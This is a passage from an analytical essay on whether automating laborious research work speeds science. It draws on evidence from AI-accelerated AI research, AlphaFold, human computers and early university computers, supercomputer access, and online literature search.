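The public part of the case rests on an index of benchmark scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and that it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

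Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the redactions covered the analysis of bottlenecks. The public can therefore read METR's conclusion that nothing stood in the way of faster progress, but not the reasoning behind it.

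If researchers' labour is only one input, it must have sped up by far more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) A model's capabilities depend on both its algorithms and the computing power used to train it. If the growth of computing power did not speed up, algorithms must have been improving two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Researchers also find the easiest ideas first, so keeping up the new pace requires an even larger speedup in labour. Cotra estimates, with great uncertainty, that it is about tenfold.

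Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's figure. But people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. Kwa recalls an earlier METR experiment in which software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Cotra's figure is not evidence of a bottleneck, because she assumed one to calculate it.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the share that METR credits to AI. A company whose researchers become faster has good reason to buy more computing power to test their ideas. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress is proportional to

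labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

Doubling the pace would take about 3.5 times as much labour with a fixed amount of computing, but only twice as much if the company also doubled its research computing. After allowing for extra computing, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration at less than 50%. If Tadepalli is right, some of the extra speed came from spending more rather than getting more for the same money.

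AI research is also an unusually favourable case, because its experiments run on computers and often give a clear score, and researchers don't have to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover. We can therefore infer little from a doubling of its pace about how fast other sciences can go.

### Choosing which experiment to run

A tool that chose experiments well would ease a shortage of computing power, just as the chemist's program eased her shortage of tests. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The person or model being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI agent wrote and ran all the code so that programming ability would not affect the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one powerful processor.

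The researchers recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and compared 20 models with the best expert attempt. A model would count as twice as efficient if it reached the expert's score in 10 hours of computing when the expert had needed 20. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

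The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that, so they now reach an expert's result much sooner. But their final scores after the full 40 hours have doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no sign of acceleration. This is good evidence that reaching a result of a given quality takes less and less time, and weaker evidence that the quality of results is improving as quickly.

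Jaffe and Sherburn also tested prediction directly, by giving models descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with the results of earlier ones, and asking them to predict the scores. The models have closed about half of the gap between a crude forecast that repeats the previous score and the best forecast that random variation allows. A researcher who can predict a result can skip that experiment and use the computing for one whose outcome is in doubt.

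None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the literature. The models mostly tuned or combined known methods. None of the experts' submissions contained a new component either. Of those, 72% combined existing methods, 20% tuned them and 8% modified them. People don't seem to invent much when they have 40 hours of computing and a fixed target, so the models' results don't prove that invention still needs people.

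The experts kept some advantages. The strongest experts measured how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1, one of the leading models, seldom repeated an experiment to check its results. The problems were also tidier than most research, since each came with a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method from two models on four of the problems, the models' efficiency fell by about half, though with so few problems the drop could have been chance. Nobody in the study had to decide which problem was worth solving.

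### What AlphaFold changed in the laboratory

Experimental biology offers a better test of how a tool affects slow physical work. AlphaFold2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Structural biologists had relied on expensive experiments to determine these shapes. In July 2021, DeepMind released free predictions for hundreds of thousands of proteins almost overnight, according to NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation*. The sudden release makes it easier to separate AlphaFold's effects from those of gradual changes in budgets or research fashions.

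*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) is the best available study of those effects. It uses data from 2017 to 2024, including the public database of experimentally determined protein structures, and finds that the rate of these experiments hardly changed. If predictions were simply a cheap replacement for experiments, the rate should have fallen sharply. One reason it didn't may be that a predicted shape is often just the starting point. Researchers may still need an experiment to see how a protein changes shape or binds to a drug, and a good prediction makes some of those experiments easier. Combining the two methods also gives biologists more confidence in a structure.

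Kellogg Insight's *What happens when AI transforms a specialized field overnight* reports that Hill and Stein found scientists quickly began studying a broader range of proteins after AlphaFold, which they call a "floodlight" effect. Some of the newly studied proteins had been impractical to study by experiment, and there may have been too few structural biologists to meet the demand, so scientists had not necessarily neglected them for lack of interest. In these cases, determining the structure was a bottleneck, and AlphaFold removed it.

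Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, found a similar change among experimenters. Across 245,396 experimental structures, they showed that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold2's release. The number of experiments can therefore stay the same while the proteins being studied change.

Evidence on output is more modest. In *The Impacts of AI at Scale*, Yu used difference-in-differences to estimate AlphaFold's effect on structural biologists, with other life scientists as the comparison group. The structural biologists published no more papers than they otherwise would have, but citations to their new projects rose by 10%. Other life scientists could also use AlphaFold, so if it helped them too, the comparison would understate its benefits.

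The Innovation Growth Lab (2025) studied a broader sample of 5 million academic publications as well as clinical articles. It found that AlphaFold2 encouraged exploration but had a "moderate and mixed" effect on patents, clinical articles and research on disease (*AI and science are colliding*). One would expect this result if later stages, such as drug testing, limit the pace, but one would also expect it after only a few years, whatever the final effect.

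### Can decades of progress fit into years?

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expects AI to let biologists make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind says designing a drug now takes ten years on average, and has suggested that with AI it might take months or even weeks. Agrawal and colleagues quote both, and caution that executives who need to raise money have an interest in sounding optimistic.

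The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise GDP by no more than 0.9% over ten years. He left out any effect of AI on the process of science because he thought large advances there were unlikely within the decade. His estimate is therefore a weaker rebuttal to Dario Amodei than it seems, since it assumes an answer to the question on which the two disagree.

Jones and Tonetti do include research in their forecasts, and weak links still slow everything down. In their model, automation produces more ideas, which lead to more automation. If AI continues the broad pattern of past automation, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If instead the whole economy comes to behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. Jones and Tonetti call their measurement of past automation "heroic" because they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which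 tasks machines had taken over in each year.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links, which economists treat as a serious constraint. Bayesian Investor (2026), a blogger, thinks Jones has the timing wrong in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*. Jones's fastest scenario has growth of 13% a year by 2040, whereas the blogger expects at least 30% because they think machines will take over the remaining tasks sooner.

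Recent experience somewhat supports people who expect automation to come early. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies the subject closely, had expected AI to speed up AI research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. But even if biology advanced ten times as fast, the economy could still grow slowly, because most of what people buy depends on work outside biology.

Amodei's forecast for biology amounts to a tenfold speed-up. By Amdahl's law, that is impossible if more than a tenth of the original time goes to work that doesn't get faster. If that share were exactly a tenth and AI made the rest ten times faster, the overall speed-up would be only 5.3 times. Clinical trials are a serious obstacle because doctors have to wait to see whether patients get better and whether side effects appear. If a drug took ten years to develop, including six years of trials, it would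 still take six years even if AI did everything else instantly.

Amodei acknowledges bottlenecks, and there are two ways to reduce their effect. Companies could run more trials at once. Each drug would take as long as before, but more would arrive every year if there were enough patients, doctors and money. Better predictions could also keep bad drugs out of trials. If one drug in ten succeeds, a company has to take ten through trials, on average, for each one that works, and raising the success rate to one in five would halve that number. Anything like a tenfold gain would probably require both, along with much better knowledge of how drugs act in the human body. AlphaFold supplies one part of that knowledge, the shapes of proteins, and its effect on medicine so far has been modest.

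## What happened when calculation was automated

AlphaFold is only a few years old, so nobody can yet say how much it will change medicine. Electronic computers took over scientific calculation in the 1950s and 1960s, long enough ago that historians and economists have studied both the people who used to do it by hand and the research that depended on it.

### Calculation by hand

Until the middle of the 20th century, a "computer" was usually a person who did calculations for a living. Astronomers were among the first to organise such people into teams. In the 1750s, the French mathematician Alexis Clairaut and two colleagues spent months calculating when Halley's comet would return, and they were wrong by 31 days. According to PSW Science's *The 2,132nd Meeting of the Society*, a report of a lecture on human computers, the mathematician Jean d'Alembert called the work "more laborious than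 deep" and thought it added nothing to the understanding of comets, so he rejected the insight claim, at least for this kind of labour. The historian David Grier, quoted in a review in The New Atlantis, thought the accuracy of the result mattered less than Clairaut's discovery that several people could work on parts of a long calculation at once.

The British *Nautical Almanac*, which began in 1767, turned calculation into regular employment. Sailors used its tables of the Moon's position to find their longitude. Nevil Maskelyne, the Astronomer Royal, sent out sheets of instructions with blanks for the answers, which Times Higher Education's *Any ciphers with your supper, sir?* compares to computer programs. The historian Daston writes in *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950* that Maskelyne's human computers worked at home, often with help from their families. One person did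 a month's calculations, a second repeated them and a third compared the two. Later the work moved into offices. Edwin Dunkin was 17 when he started at the Royal Observatory in 1838 and spent his first day, from eight in the morning until eight at night, calculating positions of Mercury.

Gaspard de Prony, a French engineer, divided the labour further. In the 1790s he had to produce tables of logarithms and trigonometric functions to suit France's new decimal measures, including some 200,000 logarithms to at least 14 decimal places. Daston reports that he had read Adam Smith's account of a pin factory and decided to manufacture logarithms in the same way. In *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*, he recalled dividing his workers into three groups. Four or five distinguished mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight people who knew some advanced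 mathematics turned them into numbers. The third group needed only to add and subtract. Daston puts its size at 70 or 80, though surviving salary lists suggest that no more than about 25 worked on the tables at any one time.

The third group could manage with so little mathematics because of the method of differences. Take the square numbers, the differences between neighbouring squares, and the differences between those differences:

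| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| First differences | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | |
| Second differences | 2 | 2 | 2 | | |

The second difference is always 2. To find the next square, a worker adds 2 to 9 to get 11, then adds 11 to 25 to get 36. She doesn't need to multiply or even know what a square is. With logarithms, no row of differences is exactly constant, but over a short stretch one of the later rows is close enough to constant that the method still works. The second group calculated new starting values for each stretch.

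Each worker did about 1,000 additions or subtractions a day, and everything was done twice to catch mistakes. De Prony noticed that the workers with the "most limited intelligence" made the fewest errors. The English mathematician Charles Babbage concluded that a machine could replace them. Calculation had been reduced to explicit rules long before anyone could build a reliable machine to do it. Daston thinks that de Prony's second group deserves more attention than the third, because it worked out how to break hard mathematics into simple steps. That skill remained in demand after the machines arrived. The tables were never published in full, and hardly anyone used them.

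### What became of the human computers

Mechanical calculators did not save much labour at first, and the bottleneck moved from arithmetic to supervision. The staff of the *Nautical Almanac* began using them in earnest around 1930, under superintendent Leslie Comrie. He estimated that calculating the Moon's positions with a leased punched-card machine would cost £607, compared with £500 a year by the old method. His staff would have to punch twelve million figures onto 300,000 cards. For another set of tables, Comrie could once tell an experienced colleague to "Do the Moon Transit" and wait four or five months for the results. Now six or seven people shared the job, and they needed 100 to 120 sets of instructions. Preparing work for the machines and their operators took up 20% to 30% of the whole calculation.

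The new methods still cost at least 20% less, partly because the new staff earned less. The machines had to stay in the office, so the almanac stopped sending work to well-paid people who calculated at home and instead hired unmarried women on junior wages. Daston argues that the machines of this period shifted the mental burden of calculation to other people without making it much lighter.

Electronic computers eventually ended the occupation of human computer. Light's *When Computers Were Women* reports that nearly 200 young women worked as human computers during the Second World War on the American ballistics project that led to ENIAC. ENIAC, the first electronic computer in the United States, was designed to automate these calculations. Six women became its programmers, some of whom had already been human computers for the military. The National Women's History Museum's *Women and Computing*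 notes that nobody knew in advance what programming the machine would involve.

The best-known human computers worked at the Langley laboratory in Virginia, which later became part of NASA. *When the Computer Wore a Skirt* (McLennan and Gainer, 2012) says that its first pool, in 1935, had five women. Hundreds more joined over the next 30 years. Smithsonian Magazine's *Hidden Figures and Human Computers* (2018) says that electronic computers made their profession obsolete, but that Katherine Johnson, Dorothy Vaughan and Mary Jackson became known as engineers, programmers and mathematicians. Computer History Museum's *Hidden Figures No Longer* says that Jackson struggled for promotion for years before moving to a different department, where she could hire and promote other women.

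These three were exceptional, so their careers reveal little about what happened to the hundreds of others. The World's *These black women were the mathematicians behind American spaceflight* (2016) says only that some of Langley's African American computers became managers or engineers. The change was also slower than the dates of the first machines suggest. When a speaker from an observatory in New York State gave talks about its women computers, people in the audience remembered similar departments from as late as the 1970s, according to Dudley Observatory's *What Happened to the Women Computers?*

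Much of the arduous effort in science before computers came from people who received little credit for the discoveries it supported. A defender of the insight claim would have trouble arguing that science needed this labour, because the scientists who used the results had not done the arithmetic, and the women who did it often had no say in its purpose.

### Computers arrive at universities

The effect on research itself is harder to establish, because science was expanding rapidly after the war for many other reasons. Aldighieri and Malpassi (2026), in *Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science*, made the most careful attempt to isolate the contribution of computers. The two economists used old surveys and university archives to list 2,200 computers installed at 184 American universities, mostly in the 1950s and 1960s, and linked them to records of papers published by researchers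 at those universities.

Early computers were so expensive that similar universities often acquired them years apart. A UNIVAC I, one of the first commercial models, cost $1.5 million in 1951, or about $15 million in today's money. New York University got one in 1952, but the University of Chicago did not get one until 1958, when the manufacturer donated it. For most of this period, researchers could use only the computer on their own campus because universities had no networks for sharing computers. Staff at Oregon State University had access to a computer in Los Angeles, but some had to travel there to correct their programs.

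Aldighieri and Malpassi also needed to know which subjects stood to gain most. For each subject, they counted the share of papers from 1940 to 1944 that contained terms such as "slide rule", "desk calculator" or "matrix inversion". Subjects whose share was above the median for their broad area of science counted as exposed to the new technology. The early dates matter because, with papers from the 1960s, a subject booming on government money might have counted as exposed only because it had bought more computer time. The boom would then have been wrongly attributed to computers.

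They then used a triple-difference design, which adds a third comparison to the difference-in-differences method. Suppose one university gets a computer and another does not, and both publish papers in exposed subjects and in other subjects. The numbers here are invented.

| | Papers before | Papers after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer, exposed subjects | 10 | 18 | +8 |
| Computer, other subjects | 10 | 14 | +4 |
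| No computer, exposed subjects | 10 | 13 | +3 |
| No computer, other subjects | 10 | 12 | +2 |

At the university with the computer, exposed subjects gained four more papers than other subjects did. At the university without one, they gained one more. The estimated effect is the difference between these two figures:

(8 − 4) − (3 − 2) = 3

A large grant that helped all subjects at the first university equally would raise both of its rows and cancel out. If exposed subjects were growing faster across the whole country, that growth would also appear in the second university's figures. The method fails if something else helped the exposed subjects at the first university just when the computer arrived, as would happen if the university hired a group of ambitious physicists and bought them a computer.

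Aldighieri and Malpassi found that ten years after a university installed its first computer, the computer had raised the number of papers in exposed physical science subjects by about 15%, and citations per paper by about 22%, relative to unexposed subjects. In the social sciences, it had raised papers by about 10% and citations per paper by about 32%. They found no clear effect in the life and health sciences, where their measure of exposure also poorly predicted which subjects later used computers.

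These figures leave out any benefit that computers brought to every subject alike. In the invented example, the computer might have led to some of the four extra papers in other subjects. Aldighieri and Malpassi therefore also ran an ordinary difference-in-differences analysis for each subject in the physical and social sciences. Subjects near the top of the scale for reliance on calculation published 31% more papers after a computer arrived, and those near the bottom published 17% more. Citations per paper rose by 51% and 24% respectively. The gap between top and bottom is more reliable than the separate figures, because a university that was growing in other ways would have seen gains in every subject.

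Computers also changed the kind of research people did. Aldighieri and Malpassi used AI models to sort about 269,000 papers by method. After a computer arrived, the share of empirical papers fell, although their number still grew. The shares of papers about methods and simulation rose, and the share of theory papers seems to have risen too, but the evidence for that is weaker. Simulations averaged only about 1% of research in this period, so their share rose from a very low base.

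### Old ideas and new machines

Aldighieri and Malpassi conclude that these fields had been short of computing power rather than ideas. They argue that the benefits would have taken longer to appear if researchers had first needed to think of new uses for computers. And if computers had only made routine papers easier to produce, the average paper should have attracted fewer citations, but it attracted more.

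They also found that, compared with similar papers, those that mentioned computers cited more recent work in general, but their oldest reference was about 1.3 years older. These old references were also more likely to be "sleeping beauties", papers that became popular only after years of neglect. We would expect this if researchers were going back to ideas that had once been impractical.

Weather forecasting is their clearest example. In 1922, the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson published a method for calculating the weather from the laws of physics. A forecaster divides the atmosphere into a grid, records the pressure, wind and temperature in each cell, calculates how these will change over a short time, and repeats the calculation from the new values. Doing this by hand took far longer than the weather took to change. In 1950, Jule Charney and colleagues used the ENIAC computer to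 make the first successful forecast of this kind.

Protein crystallography is similar. When X-rays pass through a crystal, they scatter into a pattern of spots, and a crystallographer has to add together many waves to work out where the atoms are. People could do this by hand for small molecules but not for proteins. In 1958, John Kendrew used EDSAC, an early computer at Cambridge, to find the structure of myoglobin, the first protein whose three-dimensional structure anyone had determined. He shared the 1962 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Max Perutz.

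In both examples, researchers needed a new idea as well as a new machine. Richardson worked out one forecast by hand, and it was badly wrong. Doing the same calculation faster would not have corrected it. Charney's team succeeded partly because they used simpler equations that avoided the problem. Crystallographers could not calculate a protein's structure from the spots alone, because the spots do not record how the waves line up with one another. Perutz showed in the early 1950s that attaching heavy atoms to a protein could supply this information.

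Quantum chemistry may be a better example for Aldighieri and Malpassi. The physicist Paul Dirac observed in 1929 that the laws were known but the equations were "too complicated to be soluble". In 1950 Frank Boys used the EDSAC computer to calculate a molecule's properties directly from those laws. Chemists still had to invent approximations that a computer could handle.

The statistics are compatible with this more modest reading. They show that computing was a bottleneck in subjects that relied on calculation, and that removing it helped within ten years. They don't show that it was the only bottleneck, because ten years is long enough for researchers to have new ideas, especially about how to use a new machine.

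### Selection, citations and the work that remained

Before their universities had a computer, researchers who later took up computing had already published about 22% more papers and received about 60% more citations than those who never did, so simply comparing users with non-users is misleading. Aldighieri and Malpassi found that papers mentioning computers received about 20% more citations than other papers by the same person. But scientists with limited computer time may have saved it for their best projects, which would have been cited more anyway.

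The triple-difference results are less vulnerable to this problem because they compare universities and subjects instead of individual users. But the terms used to identify exposed subjects included "differential equation" and "data analysis", which suggest that a subject was mathematical, not that anyone spent long hours calculating. American governments also funded mathematical subjects heavily during the Cold War. The design removes the effect of funding that reached these subjects everywhere, but not of funding that reached them only at particular universities when those universities bought computers. The separate analysis of each subject used a narrower list of terms and still found larger gains where calculation had been more important, which makes funding a less likely explanation.

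The number of people publishing in exposed subjects also rose relative to other subjects, so some of the extra papers may have come from extra researchers instead of higher research productivity. The computers might have attracted those researchers, but that would be a different effect from making each researcher more productive.

Citations also do not measure discovery directly, because a paper that describes a useful program can attract many of them without revealing anything new about nature. Other researchers cited computer papers unusually often as the source of a method or concept, and less often as evidence for a finding, but this difference explains only about a tenth of computer papers' citation advantage. Patents did not cite computer papers more often than other papers. Computer papers also scored no higher on the disruption index, though this may reflect the index more than the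 papers.

The subjects with the most routine calculation gained the most when it was automated, at least as measured by papers and citations. If Weber was right to warn researchers against handing over all such calculation, these subjects should have suffered most. Their gains are probably the best historical evidence against the view that people must do the laborious parts of research themselves.

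But early computers replaced only de Prony's third group. Scientists still chose the problem, found the equations, broke them into steps and decided whether the answer made sense, and they may have gained much of their insight from doing so. When John Glenn was preparing to orbit the Earth in 1962, he wanted Katherine Johnson to check the electronic computer's figures. We therefore cannot learn from the history of computing what happens when a machine also does the work of the first two groups, as AI now does in some mathematical research. That history also provides little evidence for or against the training claim, since scientists who no longer calculated by hand still had to know their field, and now had to learn programming too.

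### More computing for those who already had some

By the 21st century most scientists had computers, but few had as much computing power as they wanted. *Innovation Under Resource Constraints* (Boudou and McKeon, 2024) studies what happened when some got more. Its evidence comes from XSEDE, a network of supercomputers that the US National Science Foundation funded and researchers could apply to use.

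A committee first judged how much computing each project needed, without knowing how much was available. There was never enough, so administrators cut the awards by a formula. Two projects with the same needs could receive different amounts because one application came in when the machines were busier. Boudou and McKeon could therefore compare projects without the usual worry that the best ones had received the most computing.

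Across 711 projects, receiving an extra 10 percentage points of the computing that a project needed led to about 15% more papers, or roughly one more for the average project, which produced 6.4. This gain is surprisingly large, because the average project already received 90% of what it needed, so 10 points amounts to only 11% more computing. This may be because some simulations are of little use unless researchers can run them in full. But most of the papers were counted because they acknowledged XSEDE, so a researcher who moved work there from another machine would also have appeared more productive. Boudou and McKeon think that few researchers had a good alternative to XSEDE.

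More computing also broadened what researchers studied. Their topics were about 5% less common among other XSEDE users, and their most adventurous papers moved further from their own earlier work. Average citations did not change, unlike in the 1950s and 1960s, but each project's least-cited paper received fewer citations than before. Boudou and McKeon suspect that this is because the topics were unpopular, not because the work was poor, since the papers appeared in equally good journals. Researchers may also have already used their limited computing time on their most promising ideas, leaving weaker ones for the extra time.

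The benefits still vary between subjects. HPCwire's *Making the Case for HPC Just Got Easier* (2015) describes a study from Clemson University in which chemistry departments with access to a leading supercomputer were twice as efficient as those without. The advantage was 35% in civil engineering and zero in economics, English and, more surprisingly, computer science. Universities that can afford supercomputers probably differ from others in ways that also help chemists, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

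A field can move away from methods that depend on calculation even as calculation gets cheaper, as happened in economics. In the 1970s some economists used large computers to build models of whole economies. Computing became much cheaper around 1980, but by then the economist Robert Lucas had persuaded many colleagues that such models could not reliably predict the effects of new policies, and the models fell out of favour. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *How the computer transformed economics. And didn't* points out that economists turned instead to quasi-experiments, such as difference-in-differences, which need very little computing power. Most economists did not find the results of simulations convincing, and simulations never became as respectable in economics as they did in physics or biology.

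## What happened when literature search was automated

Easier calculation did little to help researchers find one another's papers. For most of the 20th century, they walked to a library, leafed through the latest journals and looked up titles and authors in printed indexes, which mainly covered the leading journals. If a reference looked promising, they had to find the volume on the shelves or ask another library for a copy. The University of Washington's *Echo Chambers in Science?* divides the change that followed into two phases. Papers first became available digitally, and then search engines let scholars search huge numbers of them at once.

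Google launched Google Scholar in 2004. It searched the full text of papers and listed the most relevant first. Its co-creator Anurag Acharya recalls in NDTV's *Google Scholar Turns 10 Next Week* that earlier services had listed the newest first. By 2014, nearly 60% of scientists surveyed by *Nature* used Google Scholar regularly.

These tools saved researchers time finding and obtaining papers, but not reading them. Researchers also had more to read. *On the Shoulders of Giants* (Verstak, Acharya and colleagues, 2014) reports that the number of papers published each year nearly tripled between 1990 and 2013. Search engines are therefore more relevant to the labour claim than to the training claim.

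### When China lost Google

The best evidence that those hours mattered comes from China's loss of Google search in 2010. At the end of 2009, Google had about 40% of the search market in mainland China, and Baidu had nearly all the rest. In January 2010, after a cyber-attack that originated in China, Google decided to stop censoring its Chinese results. The dispute escalated quickly, and from 30 June people in mainland China could hardly reach Google's search engine. Baidu favoured results in Chinese, so researchers mainly lost access to foreign information. In a *Nature* survey of almost 800 Chinese researchers shortly before, more than 80% used Google to find academic papers.

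Hussinger and Palladini (2024), in *Information accessibility and knowledge creation*, used difference-in-differences to estimate how the withdrawal affected economists. Economists need little equipment and publish almost everything in journals, so a change in their output is easier to trace to a change in information. The study compared the English-language journal articles of 1,141 economists in mainland China with those of 1,004 in Hong Kong and Taiwan from 2007 to 2017. Output in the two groups followed parallel trends before the withdrawal. Afterwards, the mainland economists published about 28% less than they otherwise would have and received about 30% fewer citations.

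Both figures split credit for each paper among its authors, so a four-author paper counts as a quarter of a paper for each. By this measure the economists had already been publishing little, so the 28% fall came to about 0.08 papers a year, or one paper every twelve or thirteen years.

Hussinger and Palladini ranked economists by their citations per paper before the withdrawal. The top quarter lost 39.5% of their papers and 37.5% of their citations, while the bottom quarter lost 20% of their papers and no measurable share of their citations, so Google had apparently been helping the strongest researchers most. Working at an elite university didn't reduce the losses, but economists with foreign co-authors lost only 20% of their papers and 22% of their citations, presumably because colleagues abroad could tell them about new work.

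The fall was visible in 2011, which is surprisingly fast because economics papers often take a year or more to get into print. Hussinger and Palladini suggest that publication was delayed because authors revising papers for journals could no longer easily look up the extra literature they needed. As support, they report no effect among economists who had published in the top journals, where reviewing is slower. But slow reviewing would only postpone a fall, and their data run for seven years after the withdrawal. That check also used only about 300 of the study's 16,750 yearly observations, too few to support a firm conclusion.

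The effect then faded, perhaps because people found other ways to search. In a 2015 survey of 371 people at Tsinghua University in Beijing, 26% said they could regularly get around the block with a virtual private network. The study left out anyone who did not publish both before and after 2010, so it missed economists who gave up research. Some citations may have been lost because other mainland economists could no longer find their colleagues' papers, not because the papers were worse. Hussinger and Palladini acknowledge that smaller changes in Chinese policy at the time could also have contributed.

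Their estimate therefore describes the effect of one field suddenly losing a tool that people had built their work around. They warn against assuming that gaining the same tool would raise output by as much. Even so, the result counts against the view that laborious searching makes research better. The mainland economists had to work harder to find papers. If that work had given them compensating insights, each of their papers should have attracted more citations, but citations per paper fell by 29%.

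### Did online journals narrow science?

A tool can save researchers time and still lead them to a smaller part of the literature. James Evans argued in *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship* (2008) that online journals had done this. Evans, who later worked on the studies of ageing scientists and disruption, combined data on 34 million articles and their citations from 1945 to 2005 with records of which journals were online between 1998 and 2005.

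For each article, he compared the average age of its references with how many years of back issues were online when it cited them. Open Access News (2008) reports that for each additional year of a journal's back issues online, the articles researchers cited from it were about a month younger on average. Researchers also cited fewer different articles, and The Scholarly Kitchen's *Online Journal Paradox* (2008) puts the drop at 14% for each additional year online.

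Evans's explanation is a version of the insight claim. In a passage reproduced in *Impact of Online Journals on Citation Rates* (2008), he suggested that poor indexes had unintentionally helped researchers. People leafing through a printed journal passed unrelated articles while looking for the one they wanted, which may have led them to make broader comparisons and look further into the past. People searching online could go straight to what their colleagues already thought important, and so agree sooner, after considering fewer ideas.

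Larivière, Gingras and Archambault (2008), in *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007*, replied to Evans that citations were spreading out. They counted the citations that more than 27 million papers received within a few years of publication. About half of the papers from the early 1970s had been cited at least once after two years. For papers from 2005, the share was 80% in medicine, 60% in natural science and engineering, and 55% in the social sciences.

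They also calculated what share of papers, counting from the most cited, received 80% of all citations. In medicine, that share rose from 24% in 1990 to 33% in 2005. In the social sciences, it rose from 19% to 28%. Only the humanities showed no such trend.

Evans had measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which competition authorities use to judge whether a few firms dominate a market. The index adds up the squares of the shares:

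HHI = s₁² + s₂² + ... + sₙ²

where s₁ is the first paper's share of all citations, and so on. Larivière and colleagues found that this index had fallen too. But the index falls almost automatically as a literature grows. If 100 papers share the citations equally, it is 100 × 0.01² = 0.01, and if 1,000 papers do, it is 0.001, although nothing has become more equal. Their other two measures are better evidence.

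### How both sides could be right

Evans estimated what online access did to a journal's citations, while Larivière and colleagues measured the overall trend, whatever its causes. If longer reference lists alone would have raised the share of papers with a citation from 60% to 75%, and online access lowered it by five points, the overall trend would be a rise of ten points, but a perfect study of online access would find a fall of five. Larivière and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data on which articles were online, but they still conclude that Evans's effect must be marginal or an artefact because the overall trend went the other way. That conclusion is too strong, since other causes can outweigh a substantial effect.

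The treatment of papers that nobody cites also matters. Kozlowski, Andersen and Larivière (2023), in *Uncited articles and their effect on the concentration of citations*, used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every paper has the same number of citations and approaches 1 when a single paper has them all. This invented example has ten papers in each period:

| | Citations to each paper | Gini, all ten papers | Gini, cited papers only |
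|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| After | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.35 | 0.28 |

Suppose that four uncited papers in a group of ten gain one citation each and no paper loses any. A researcher who counts all ten papers would conclude that citations have spread out. But one who works from reference lists would miss the four papers while they were uncited, and so would conclude that inequality had appeared where there was none.

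Something similar happened in the real literature, where the share of papers still uncited after ten years fell from 34% for those published in 1980 to 11% for those published in 2010. When Kozlowski and colleagues included uncited papers, citation concentration fell by 5% to 8% from 1980 to 2020. When they worked from reference lists, which omit uncited papers, it rose by 4% to 7%. Including uncited papers seems better for measuring how much of the literature researchers use. But most of the decline in concentration came between about 1990 and 2005 or 2010. Since then, concentration has levelled off or risen, depending on the method, so the long-term decline provides little evidence that modern search engines spread citations more widely.

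### Older papers and better rankings

Evans's claim that references were getting younger has held up less well. Verstak and colleagues found that 36% of citations in 2013 went to articles at least ten years old, up from about 28% in 1990. The share rose in 231 of 261 subject categories, though it barely changed in chemistry and engineering as a whole. The increase after 2002, when publishers were digitising their archives and search engines were improving, was about twice the increase before. The rapid growth of the literature should have lowered the share, because there were many more recent papers to cite.

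Verstak and colleagues all worked for Google, and Acharya had helped create Google Scholar, so they had an interest in this conclusion. They cite research by Larivière and colleagues which found that the useful life of papers had been growing since the 1970s, long before anyone could search for them on the web. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Growing Impact of Older Articles* (2014) concluded that digital publishing and better search could explain only part of the trend.

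In *The role of online search platforms in scientific diffusion*, Drivas (2024) tried to isolate the effect of Google Scholar. He matched papers from the 1950s and 1960s with newer ones, including papers from the 1980s, that had a similar citation pattern before 2004 (LSE Impact Blog, *How Google Scholar transformed research*, 2025). After Google Scholar's launch, the older papers gained citations. As papers became easier to find, people outside their broad field also used them more, while the results within the same field were mixed. Drivas concludes that distant fields may have combined their knowledge less in recent decades, but that search platforms are not the cause.

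This comparison is more informative than an overall trend. But publishers were putting their old issues online at about the same time, so it is hard to separate the effect of a better search engine from the effect of having more papers to search.

The design of the search tools may explain much of the remaining disagreement. Evans's records of online availability end in 2005, when Google Scholar was barely a year old. Most of the researchers he studied would have used services that listed the newest papers first, which should make references younger. But Google Scholar's ranking favours highly cited papers, which tend to be old, as Martin-Martin, Orduna-Malea and colleagues (2016) observe in *Back to the past*. Older references therefore don't prove that researchers are reading more widely. If everyone cites the same classic papers from 1975, references will be older but the range of ideas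 will be smaller.

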